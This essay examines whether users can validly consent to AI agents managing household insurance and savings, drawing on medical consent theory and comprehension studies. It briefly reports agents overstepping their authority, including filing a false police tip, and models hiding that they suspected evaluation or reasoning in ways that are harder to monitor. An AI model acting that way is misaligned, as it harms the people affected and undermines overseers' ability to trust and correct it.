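# Can users meaningfully consent to delegating decisions to AI systems they cannot understand?

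## Consent, delegation and opaque AI agents

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A surgeon who operates without it ordinarily commits assault, and someone who moves money out of another person's account without it commits theft. Much of the modern theory of consent comes from medicine, where doctors can usually explain what an operation involves when they ask for permission. People now give similar permissions to AI agents, systems that take actions for a user, such as buying, booking or moving money, with little or no approval of each step. The user seldom knows how the agent reaches its decisions, and often the provider (the company that builds or operates the agent and can change it) cannot explain them in detail either.

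A user might let an AI agent manage the household's insurance and savings. The agent reads the policies and bank statements, compares offers, and can cancel one contract and sign another without asking first. The provider updates the underlying model every month. When the user clicks "I agree", nobody can list the contracts the agent will sign over the following year, and the model versions that will select most of them do not exist yet.

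### What consent does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives consent a fixed structure in which person A consents to B's doing something to A, under a certain description. The description limits what A has permitted. In the entry's example, a man lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam. He has permitted the touch only as an examination, so the same touch for some other purpose would still wrong him. Similarly, telling a household's AI agent to "switch our home insurance when another policy gives the same cover for less" does not permit it to switch to a cheaper policy that drops flood damage.

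Consent is valid when it makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Bioethicists usually require that the person has the capacity to make that kind of decision, has adequate information, and chooses voluntarily, free of coercion. Many philosophers also require an act of consent, such as a signature, a spoken yes or a click, because the other party cannot rely on willingness that the person hasn't expressed.

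The condition about information requires whoever asks for consent to disclose the relevant facts and whoever gives it to understand them. A provider can meet the first requirement on its own, by publishing a long and accurate document, but the second also depends on the user. The second requirement is called the understanding condition, and philosophers disagree about which facts a person must grasp for their consent to be valid.

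Good results do not make up for a lack of valid consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial intervention in someone's body or private sphere without valid consent is impermissible even if it would help the person, physicians recommend it and others would benefit. By the same reasoning, an agent that moved the household's money to a better savings account without authority would wrong the user, even though it made them richer. A mistaken transfer is usually easier to repair than a mistaken operation, so the standards for household decisions may reasonably be lower than those for surgery. But mistakes in household decisions can also cause serious harm, as when a family learns after a fire that its insurance has lapsed.

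One reason to require consent is that it protects people, who are normally the best judges of their own good and care about it more than anyone else does. This reason is weaker where outsiders judge better, and the encyclopedia entry raises the possibility that patients will refuse treatments that reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. Another reason is autonomy, a person's rule over their own affairs, which a stranger who chooses well can violate as easily as one who chooses badly. If consent were only a safeguard against bad outcomes, an AI agent's long record of good switches might serve the same purpose. But if consent also determines who is in charge of the household's affairs, a good record doesn't show whether the user ever put the agent in charge.

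### From permission to delegation

Much of what the household gives its agent goes beyond permission for an act. A patient who consents to an appendix removal makes the choice, and the surgeon carries it out. In delegation, B receives authority to choose for A within some domain, and B's choices then count as A's. Medicine has this arrangement too. When a patient lacks capacity, rules pass the authority to consent to a proxy or to the patient's advance directive, a document that sets out wishes beforehand. A proxy who agrees to an operation exercises the patient's power of consent on the patient's behalf. An agent that signs an insurance contract is in a comparable position, since the insurer treats the signature as the household's own.

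Delegation begins with an act of consent, in which the user permits the provider's system to read the accounts, spend money and bind the household to contracts. A user who approves a specific act, such as "Move us to this policy at this price", can check each term, whereas "Look after our insurance" covers a whole domain and leaves the specific acts to be decided later. If the user disputes a switch, one question is whether they validly consented to the delegation, and another is whether that switch fell within it. An agent can choose badly and still act within its authority, but it can also act outside it. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts cases from 2026 in which agents did so, including Anthropic agents that submitted a false tip to a real police department.

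Permission releases somebody from a duty. The software performs the switch, but the provider had the duty to leave the household's money alone, so B, the party that needs the release, is the provider. Whatever the provider later does to the agent is therefore part of the arrangement that the user accepted.

Ordinary consent stays manageable because it has limits. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, list the usual ones: a specific purpose, a clear scope, identifiable responsible parties, a time limit and a meaningful way to withdraw. They discuss personal data that companies use to train generative models, rather than agents that act for a user, but the list applies well enough to agents too. The household's purpose is clear, but the scope is loose, the arrangement has no end date, and the responsible parties are hard to identify even though the app carries a single logo.

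People who hire a lawyer or a fund manager seldom understand the work, and few would call the arrangement void for that reason. But a client can ask the lawyer for reasons, and another lawyer can judge them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, sets out what real oversight of an agent would require: the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating or contesting a decision. Agents make each of these harder to achieve. A supervisor may see only the final output, although the decisive event happened earlier, in a call to an outside tool or in a subtask that the agent delegated. Another company may hold the logs, and the agent may act faster than anyone could review. A household user might see only one message about a new policy and the yearly saving.

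### How far agents act alone

How much a user hands over depends on what agents can do unsupervised. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). To estimate it, the researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and run the models on the same tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on METR's original chart, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast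 and becoming harder to measure.

These results concern coding and AI research, and they do not apply directly to a family's finances. A 50% success rate is a poor standard for any task that moves savings. Models also do better where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

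Buying insurance involves both kinds of task. An agent can verify a premium in seconds. But a household may learn whether its policy was a good choice only when a pipe bursts, perhaps years later, and may never learn if it never makes a claim. Still, a person can compare a dozen home policies in perhaps an afternoon and sign up for one in minutes. AI agents seem capable of work of that size. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute describes agents that can use tools, browse the internet and take on open-ended tasks. It lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where agents may work autonomously, and warns that the limits of many techniques for monitoring them are poorly understood.

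### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the user, experts or both lack a usable explanation of why it decides as it does. Opacity in the household has three sources, which call for different remedies.

The simplest source of opacity is the user's lack of expertise. Most people do not know how a language model works, and quite a few could not explain how the excess on their car insurance works. An engineer or an insurance broker may well be able to explain it to them. More time, better teaching or an independent adviser could close much of the gap, as they can for a patient facing an operation.

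Even experts cannot fully explain how a language model reaches its answers. The model encodes its internal state as long lists of numbers, called activations. Engineers can read every number, but they cannot tell from the numbers alone what the model is representing or why it settles on one answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description probably contains much of the original's information. Training does not directly reward the descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6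 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

Such tools fall well short of a full explanation, which is no longer the main aim of interpretability research at two leading laboratories. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally, long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems already in use misbehave, and the team now puts more effort into detecting this misbehaviour and tracing its causes. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

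The user also cannot rely on the agent's own account of its reasons. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers check that text for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the household's agent writes that it changed insurers to save money, the explanation may be true but leave out the deciding factor.

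Some researchers are more hopeful. Nick Cammarata, of the AI startup Goodfire, argues that neural networks may be far more legible than his field had assumed. His evidence includes a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. It turned out to be detecting a V shape that the two have in common. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata may turn out to be right, in which case experts will understand these systems better, but users who consent today do so without that explanation.

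The remaining problem is that the provider will change the model later, which better science would do little to fix. If the provider updates the model monthly, even a perfect explanation given in January is out of date by February. Users are then radically ignorant, in that they cannot know what they are agreeing to when they consent, because the model will change in unforeseeable ways. The provider cannot disclose some of the missing facts because it has not yet decided what the model will be like next spring. Pistilli and Trevelin make a parallel point about data, that further training and modification move a model away from what the person originally agreed to. Jenkins and colleagues treat it as an open research problem how duties of oversight should change when a provider updates an agent or someone connects it to new tools.

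### An earlier case: biobanks

Medical researchers faced this problem first. A biobank stores human samples and health data for research that is mostly not yet planned, and many research teams may use the same samples. Scientists began to build large shared collections in the late 1990s to study the genetic contribution to common diseases, and by 2008 researchers in the United States held about 270 million specimens. Someone who gives blood to a biobank cannot learn which studies will use it in fifteen years, because nobody has designed them yet, and going back to every donor before each study is often not feasible. Biobanks therefore commonly ask for broad consent, in which donors agree to a range of future uses under continuing oversight. The comparison with AI agents is limited because an agent acts in the user's name and its mistakes affect the user's household, whereas a blood sample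 is only studied.

Even so, when information is lacking, the donor can rely on the people who run the biobank and the committees that review its research, and the household can rely on the provider and any regulators, auditors and courts that hold it to account. But neither the user nor the makers of an AI agent can fully explain it, and the provider will keep changing it. Can trust in those who govern the agent make up for the user's limited understanding when the user delegates decisions to it?

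## How much a person must understand to consent

Some writers on AI conclude that opacity rules out informed consent altogether. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that the sophistication behind AI's abilities also undermines the possibility of fully informed consent, since even the people who design a system cannot predict exactly what it will produce. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025), from a health-law centre at Harvard, describes explainable AI as an unattainable promise for medical consent, because developers themselves often struggle to understand their models. Applied to the household that hands its insurance and savings to an AI agent, the argument runs as follows:

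1. Consent to an act is valid only if the person who gives it understands what the act involves.
2. What an act of delegation involves includes how the delegate will reach its decisions.
3. Nobody understands how an opaque AI agent will reach its decisions.
4. Therefore, nobody can validly consent to delegate decisions to an opaque AI agent.

The claim that nobody understands how the agent will decide is roughly true of today's language models and certainly true of versions the provider has not built yet. So the argument depends on how much a person must understand about "what the act involves". *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper about AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, sets a demanding standard, requiring patients to understand what others do to them, "including by what means". If the means include the inner workings of the software, no patient can consent to diagnosis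 by an opaque system, and no user can consent to delegating decisions to an opaque agent.

The same standard would rule out valid consent to much of ordinary medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, reports the objection that informed consent has never required patients to understand how a treatment works. Many common medications work by mechanisms that no one has explained, and their package inserts describe only possible adverse reactions and side effects. Anyone who accepts the argument about AI agents must either deny that patients validly consent to those medications or explain why software is different.

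### Description, context and disclosure

Tom Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), separates two things that a person might have to understand to consent. One is a basic description of the act, such as that a surgeon will remove the patient's prostate. The other is the act's context: its purpose, risks and benefits, and similar facts about the alternatives. What whoever asks for consent must disclose is a separate question, since a patient who is a doctor may already understand the risks.

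A basic description for the household would be that the agent will compare policies, cancel contracts and sign new ones with the household's money. The context includes how likely a bad switch is, how much money the agent usually saves, and what else the household could do, such as hire a broker or use an agent that asks before each switch. Neither the description nor the context includes how the model computes. Someone who thinks the computation matters for consent has to show that it belongs in the description or that it affects the risks, the benefits or the comparison with other options.

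Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in a 1986 book, ask for both kinds of understanding. As Dougherty reports their view, valid consent is an autonomous authorisation, and a person cannot autonomously authorise an act without understanding its nature, purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. The understanding can come from any source and doesn't have to be complete. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements* restricts the requirement to material risks, those a reasonable patient needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. A reasonable household would want to know how often the agent leaves people underinsured, but it could probably choose between the agent and a broker without knowing what the model's activations represent.

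Some people do care about the method, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a legal standard based on what the particular patient would find pertinent, given values that other people may not share. By that standard, a user who objects on principle to insurers' use of credit scores would need to know whether the agent relies on them, but that is one fact about the agent's inputs, far less than a full explanation of its reasoning.

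According to Dougherty, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill hold that consent requires a meeting of minds, in which one party understands what the other has to disclose. If so, a provider that publishes forty pages of accurate terms has not obtained valid consent from a user who understood none of them. Opacity is less of an obstacle on this view, since a provider that cannot explain the agent's choices can still communicate that it can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also draws a lighter standard from their book, which is that restoring trust and deterring abuse requires only that people have ready access to the relevant information in case they suspect abuse, not that they be told every risk beforehand.

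### The minimal view

Gopal Sreenivasan thinks a person who consents needs to understand only what it means to consent and a basic description of what will happen to them. Researchers must still take reasonable steps to explain the rest, but the consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand that explanation. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich defend a similar position in more detail in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021). They say a person must understand three things: that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be consenting to.

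Their reason is that nobody can agree to an act without knowing which act it is. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient thinks she is asking about traffic on the highway, his "yes" is not consent to the blood draw. But a person can agree to an act without knowing its risks or purpose. For example, someone can lend a friend a car for an hour without asking why the friend needs it.

Millum and Bromwich support this with two cases about a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the second, she also knows about C but conceals it and gives the same explanation. The participant agrees both times. His consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, even though he understood the same facts in both, so the difference must lie in what the researcher did.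 By withholding C she controlled his decision, which is what Millum and Bromwich think the duty to disclose exists to prevent. She must tell him anything she knows that she has reason to think is relevant to his decision and judges he would reasonably expect to hear.

These cases are a problem for the view that people must disclose certain facts only because the other party has to understand them. They also count against the impossibility argument, since people regularly agree to take experimental drugs whose risks nobody fully knows. But they do not show that a person can validly consent while understanding nothing about the risks, because the participant knew about risks A and B and knew that there might be others.

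Even experts who officially hold a stricter view seem drawn to the minimal one. Millum and Bromwich describe a study in which Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked an expert panel what people must understand in order to give samples to a biobank. The panel agreed on a list of facts, then learned that a third of potential participants had failed to understand all of them, even after review and retesting. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood that fact. Millum and Bromwich think the experts may have been right to waver. The experts may also have wanted the research to go ahead, and people who want to sell AI agents have a similar motive to settle for less understanding.

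Even on the minimal view, the household user must know the agent's powers, because they are part of the basic description. Millum and Bromwich hold that understanding what one is consenting to means understanding how the consent changes what other people may do. A user who thinks that the agent only recommends policies has not consented to its signing them. The user has to understand that the provider's system may now spend the household's money and commit the household to contracts. This can be hard to see in advance because, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, a single task can lead to a series of smaller actions that involve several services and other AI agents.

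Millum and Bromwich are also strict about how researchers convey information. A researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls what he learns as much as if she had said nothing. They add that researchers risk invalidating consent by continuing to use explanations they know people do not understand when better ones are available. A provider that knows from its own records that almost nobody reads or understands its terms would run the same risk.

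### Whose fault the ignorance is

Dougherty considers all of these positions too simple. He builds his own account from a case, Hazardous Waste, that he takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Officials have dug up dangerous waste to move it, and a pedestrian taking a shortcut through the site is injured. Who is responsible depends not only on the pedestrian's choice to go in, but also on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, tried to limit the danger and publicised it. Dougherty concludes that if someone has a duty to help another person decide, and their failure to do so explains the other person's choice, they cannot use that choice to justify interfering with the other person's body or property.

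He then applies the principle to consent. In the case he calls Uninformed, a physician doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he signs the form and has the operation. His signature does not justify the operation, because it resulted from the physician's silence. If sterility had been irrelevant to the patient's decision, he could complain that the physician was negligent, but not that the silence had led him to consent.

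Suppose the provider of the household's agent takes commissions from insurers and hides this from a user who would have refused had they known. The user's consent fails for the same reason as the patient's. But not every breach of a duty to disclose has this effect. Dougherty imagines a political candidate who illegally conceals a donation and then accepts a dinner invitation from a neighbour who would not have invited a candidate with such a donor. The candidate has wronged the public but is not trespassing in the neighbour's house, because the disclosure rule is not meant to help people choose dinner guests. Similarly, a provider's failure to file a report with a regulator does not by itself invalidate its users' consent, unless the provider also had a duty to give users that information to help them decide.

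The duty to disclose extends only to what the provider can reasonably be expected to know. Dougherty compares a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knows that radium is dangerous, with one who does so in 2000 and keeps quiet about the danger. Only the later researcher breaches a duty to disclose. A provider that cannot explain its model, and says so, does not breach this duty either.

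But a provider can do everything it ought to and still not have valid consent. Dougherty shows this with a refugee trapped under a bombed shelter who shares no language with the medic who finds them. If the medic pulls the refugee out, there is a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could free the refugee safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse and kill the refugee before the engineers arrive. The medic could also prop up the shelter with a beam, but this would crush the refugee's foot. The medic's gestures can convey only the offer to pull the refugee out, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The consent seems valid on the minimal view, because the medic has concealed nothing and the refugee grasps the basic description of the act. Dougherty thinks it is invalid, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options.

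He concludes that valid consent requires a minimum level of understanding, regardless of what the other party can explain. The minimum covers only central facts, such as major risks and benefits and the existence of alternatives. This requirement is more plausible than the impossibility argument's. The refugee does not need to know how spinal injuries cause paralysis, and the household does not need to know how the agent's model computes. But the household does need a rough idea of what could go wrong and how likely it is. If nobody can estimate how often next month's version will make ruinous mistakes, the user lacks a fact that valid consent requires, and the provider cannot make up for this by being honest. The medic may still act in the refugee's best interests, because waiting is dangerous too. A household with adequate insurance is rarely in such an emergency, so the provider can usually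 leave the existing policy alone.

Dougherty is less sure that people must always grasp a basic description of the act. Suppose someone asks a friend, "I'd like to surprise you by doing something to you unannounced. May I?", and the friend agrees. The friend seems to consent to an act without knowing what it is. A defender of the requirement can reply that the friend has a rough class of acts in mind and consents to any of them. This would explain why the friend has not agreed to a punch, even though it would be a surprise. But the surprise might be something the friend had never imagined, such as a stroke on the forearm that makes the fingers curl. Dougherty finds the dispute finely balanced and endorses the requirement only tentatively.

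Telling an agent to "look after our insurance" is a little like consenting to a surprise. The user has a class of acts in mind, which probably includes changing insurers but not taking out a loan against the house. If an updated agent takes out such a loan, the user can object, just as a friend who agreed to a surprise can object to being punched. It is harder to say what the user has agreed to if the agent buys a kind of insurance that did not exist when they gave the instruction.

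### Consent by people who know that they do not know

Many users realise that they do not understand how their agent works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Arnon Keren and Ori Lev that consent remains valid when people know that their comprehension is poor and therefore withhold judgement. A user who does not know whether an agent ever cancels an insurance policy before finding a replacement can ask, keep a spare policy or decline. Someone who wrongly believes that the agent never does this is relying on a falsehood and cannot allow for the mistake when deciding.

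Daniel Villiger argues that people can sometimes validly consent even when no explanation could remove their ignorance. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (Fyfe and Lanphier 2025), a response to Villiger, describes his argument, which concerns treatments that may transform the patient in ways nobody can fully anticipate. A woman who agrees to carry a child for another couple, for example, cannot be sure how she will feel when she hands over the baby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Villiger thinks such consent is valid if people know how poorly they understand what they are agreeing to and still prefer to go ahead. Somebody must first make clear to them how little they understand, so a provider could not rely on this argument if its advertising suggested that experts fully understand the agent.

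Dougherty also allows people to take responsibility for some of their own ignorance, but not for ignorance of whether major risks exist and how large they are. He considers a novice scuba diver who has never heard that pressure increases with depth. The diver cannot knowingly accept the specific dangers of pressure, but can know that something may go wrong, roughly how likely it is and how bad it would be, and that may be enough to consent.

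Suppose one provider tells the household that it cannot explain the agent's choices but that fewer than one switch in a thousand has left a customer worse off, and another says that it cannot explain the choices and has no idea how often they go wrong. A user who withholds judgement could perhaps consent to either agent on Keren and Lev's view, but only to the first on Dougherty's. Dougherty's rule seems better for a family's savings, because a family with no idea of the possible loss cannot compare using the agent with leaving the money where it is. A spending cap can help. If the agent can spend only £200, the user knows the largest direct loss without being able to predict anything about the model.

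A user can withhold judgement only about questions that have occurred to them, and radical ignorance includes dangers nobody has thought of yet. People can also keep false beliefs after hearing a correct explanation. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that social robots trigger instincts that people may be unable to resist, however well informed they are. In one experiment they cite, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it used a script that fitted their cultural background. They stress that robots in the room provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen, so their argument applies only partly to an agent in a banking app. Still, a user who has read that nobody can explain the agent may keep treating its friendly messages as if they came from a careful human adviser.

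James Stacey Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, thinks that ignorance and false beliefs do not make a person's decisions less autonomous but can undermine their consent, which requires more knowledge. A user who hands over their savings in the false belief that the agent cannot buy shares may decide fully autonomously without consenting to the purchase of shares. If Taylor is right, people owe each other information for the sake of consent and not, as Faden and Beauchamp hold, for the sake of autonomy. It also follows that a provider cannot prove valid consent merely by showing that users made their own decisions.

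### Giving up the right to information

Some users could read a summary of the agent's risks but would rather just click "Agree". Dougherty thinks that, for at least some facts, this ignorance need not invalidate their consent. If the provider has met its duty to disclose and the user chooses not to read, the user, not the provider, is responsible for the resulting ignorance. When he discusses terms and conditions, he adds that they must be of reasonable length. A provider that buries a major risk in an enormous document has not met its duty, and it cannot treat the user's failure to find the risk as a choice.

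The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an argument from rights for letting patients waive informed consent. Informed consent is a patient's right, not a duty, and if it exists to serve autonomy, patients should be able to waive it autonomously. Many patients would rather leave certain decisions to their doctors. But bioethicists usually disapprove of a patient agreeing in advance to whatever the doctor considers appropriate. People also cannot give up some rights even willingly, such as the right not to become a slave. The entry suggests that the right to leave a clinical trial may be another.

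According to the entry, the easiest waivers to accept are "waiveable waivers", in which a patient asks the doctor to skip the details or decide for them until they ask to take back control. A user can tell an agent something similar: "Don't explain each switch unless I ask." The user loses little by this if the agent keeps a record that they can consult later. Agreeing never to receive an explanation, or never to take back control, is far more serious, because the user would be giving up the means of correcting the original decision. On Dougherty's account, users apparently cannot waive everything even temporarily, since they must still have some idea of the major risks and the alternatives.

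It also matters whether the user can take back the waiver in practice. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when a user revokes consent partway through a task, the message may not reach every agent involved, so an agent that misses it carries on as if it still had permission. A user who has waived explanations may not know there is anything to stop.

### Reliability without an explanation

The philosopher Samuel Director defends consent to opaque AI in medicine by distinguishing two kinds of consent. According to the University of Richmond's *Can AI Be Your Doctor* (2025), patients give first-order consent when they can learn the clinical reasoning behind a diagnosis and a recommended treatment. They give higher-order consent when they cannot learn how the AI reached its answer but know how reliable it is. Director argues that higher-order consent is compatible with opaque AI and morally worthwhile.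 He also points out that trying to make an AI system transparent often makes it less accurate, so patients who insist on an explanation may get a worse diagnosis.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* compares opaque AI diagnoses to diagnoses of idiopathic conditions, where doctors can identify the disease but not its cause. Patients still consent to treatment for these conditions, and the review finds that an opaque AI diagnosis is no more of an obstacle to consent. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* likewise argues that opaque AI does not necessarily deprive patients of the information they need to consent, but it defends only some uses of AI and relies on a revised form of informed consent.

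A doctor and a patient can consider a diagnostic system's opinion before acting on it, but the household's agent acts itself, so its user needs more than a reliability score. They need to know what the agent can do without asking, what it cannot do at all, how often it makes serious mistakes, and who is responsible for any damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found similar concerns among people who grant permissions to AI agents. Their decisions depended on the scope of the permission, the risk, the task and the environment, and they cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. Although these practitioners know far more about software than most households do, their questions were largely about what the agent might do and how to recover from it.

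How much of this the user must know depends on the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that strict consent requirements tend to be necessary when an intervention is riskier or more controversial, and when the practitioner has conflicts of interest and little supervision. A user needs to know very little to let an agent reorder washing powder, but a great deal to let one move their pension when the agent's provider earns commission on the move.

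Other writers on medical AI hold that patients lose something even when an opaque system is reliable. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison with unexplained drugs for medical outcomes, but argues that medicine also involves relations between people, and that opaque AI deprives patients of answers to important questions about their treatment. A black box's output arguably gives them no reasons at all, because nobody can follow or evaluate how the system reached it. Berman Chan similarly argues that doctors who use such systems compromise proper patient care. In *Critical Engagement* (2025), Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu want medical practitioners to understand how models arrive at their recommendations, so that they can engage critically with those recommendations.

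For home insurance, the point about critical engagement matters more than the point about personal relations, since few people buy insurance for a relationship with the broker. An error rate depends on a standard of success, which the provider usually chooses. An agent might be right 99% of the time by the standard of lowest premium for equivalent cover and still suit a family badly if it treats two policies as equivalent when only one would pay for a hotel after a flood. The family could detect this if it knew which features the agent had weighed. Advocates of explainable medical AI ask for this kind of information, which is more than a reliability score but less than a full account of the model. Director's argument seems sound for narrow tasks with an agreed standard, such as finding the cheapest identical policy. It is weaker when the agent has to decide how much risk a family should bear,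 because the user then needs to know whether the agent is pursuing the family's goals.

Higher-order information also has to exist before anyone can disclose it. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that a physician who has credible reason to think an AI tool is faulty cannot make its use acceptable by asking for the patient's consent. The evidence of safety and efficacy has to come first. If an agent's model changes every month, last year's error rate may no longer apply, and nobody has yet measured the error rates of later versions. Most of what the user can learn today about those versions concerns the provider: which tests it runs before an update, which limits it has promised to keep, and who can hold it to them. If those facts are to stand in for knowledge of the model, the user also needs to know whether the provider is trustworthy.

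## What people understand when they sign or click

Dougherty and the defenders of the minimal view disagree about how much a person must understand, but both require the person to understand at least a few facts. Researchers have tested whether people do, mostly in medicine, by quizzing them about consent forms they have read or signed. The results give a rough idea of what a household is likely to know about its AI agent after clicking "I agree".

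### Clinical trials

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined the results of 103 studies published by October 2013 to estimate how many participants understood each element of consent. The studies covered 135 groups of participants, ranging from 8 to 1,789 people.

| What participants had to understand | Share who understood |
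|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Other treatment is available if they withdraw | 64.1% |
| The use of a placebo, a dummy treatment | 53.3% |
| Randomization | 52.1% |

In a randomized trial, chance rather than a doctor decides which treatment each participant gets. Participants who miss this may believe that a doctor picked the treatment most likely to help them. People seem to have the most trouble understanding where a trial differs from ordinary care, where doctors choose the treatment and the pills are real. A household could make a similar mistake by assuming that an AI agent chooses insurance as a conscientious broker would.

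The estimates are rough because results differed widely between studies. The placebo figure also comes from only 15 groups, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 68%. Some figures are probably also too high. Although 67% of participants understood the risks, only 54.9% could name one. Participants also did worse on several elements, including their freedom to withdraw, when they had to answer in their own words than when they chose from a list.

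Less educated participants were less likely to understand randomization, placebo and the freedom to withdraw. Participants in low-income countries were also less likely to know that they could withdraw, and Tam and colleagues suggest that some may stay in a trial because they fear their doctor's disapproval. If so, a patient who says "I can't leave" may be describing their own situation accurately, even though the quiz counts that answer as wrong.

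Understanding did not improve over thirty years, despite many attempts to improve consent. Tam and colleagues offer four possible explanations: people may have reached the limit of what they can understand, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have been too weak to detect an improvement. Wu and colleagues published an updated meta-analysis in 2024, but the journal retracted it the following year (*Retraction*, 2025). A separate review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also describes patients' understanding of the basic components of consent as limited.

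### Biobanks

Biobank donors have less to understand in one respect, since nobody is experimenting on them. But they have to understand an arrangement that few people have come across. *Public Attitudes toward Biobanking of Human Biological Material for Research Purposes* (Domaradzki and Pawlikowski, 2019) describes a 2010 survey in which two-thirds of Europeans had never heard of biobanks. In other studies, many people confused donating to a biobank with having a medical examination.

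In *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent for Biobanking*, Eisenhauer, Tait and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on donors and concluded that donors poorly understood the parts of consent specific to biobanks. Most of the studies had authors or funding linked to a biobank, which is some reason for caution about the results, though people with such links would probably prefer evidence that donors understand.

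*Secondary research use of personal medical data* reports a survey of 5,258 Dutch patients and 254 German ones. It found that 76.8% of the Dutch patients and 64.6% of the German ones knew that they could withdraw, but only 59.0% and 31.9% answered correctly when asked whether outside researchers could use their data and samples. *Health care users' acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials* reports that almost half of the participants in a Ugandan study thought that staff destroyed their samples straight after the laboratory test. That would be a reasonable guess about an ordinary blood test, but biobanks are set up to keep samples.

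These studies asked people about biobanks under fairly calm conditions. Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting*, tested patients who, while waiting to see a doctor or have blood taken, had joined a real biobank. Recruiters gave them a tablet with a simplified form of about 1,200 words and stayed nearby to answer questions. Most respondents completed the survey within six days. The 114 patients in the first round answered 53% of eleven true-or-false questions correctly and 25% incorrectly, and chose "I don't know" for 22%. Nobody got every question right, and patients did particularly badly on questions about data sharing and access to their medical records.

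These eleven questions covered topics that an expert panel thought donors had to understand before they could ethically enrol. Some people do not even know they are donors. Kasperbauer and colleagues cite a study of Vanderbilt University's biobank, which for a time included patients unless they opted out. After three years, most patients still did not know the biobank existed.

### What improves understanding

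Shorter, simpler consent forms have a mixed record of improving understanding. In *Improving biobank consent comprehension* (2017), Beskow, Lin and colleagues describe a national online survey in the United States. They divided participants into four groups by education and, within each group, randomly assigned people to read either a traditional biobank consent form or a simplified one. Readers of the two forms scored about the same on a quiz afterwards. The researchers had expected the simplified form to help the least educated group in particular, but it made no significant difference to that group's scores.

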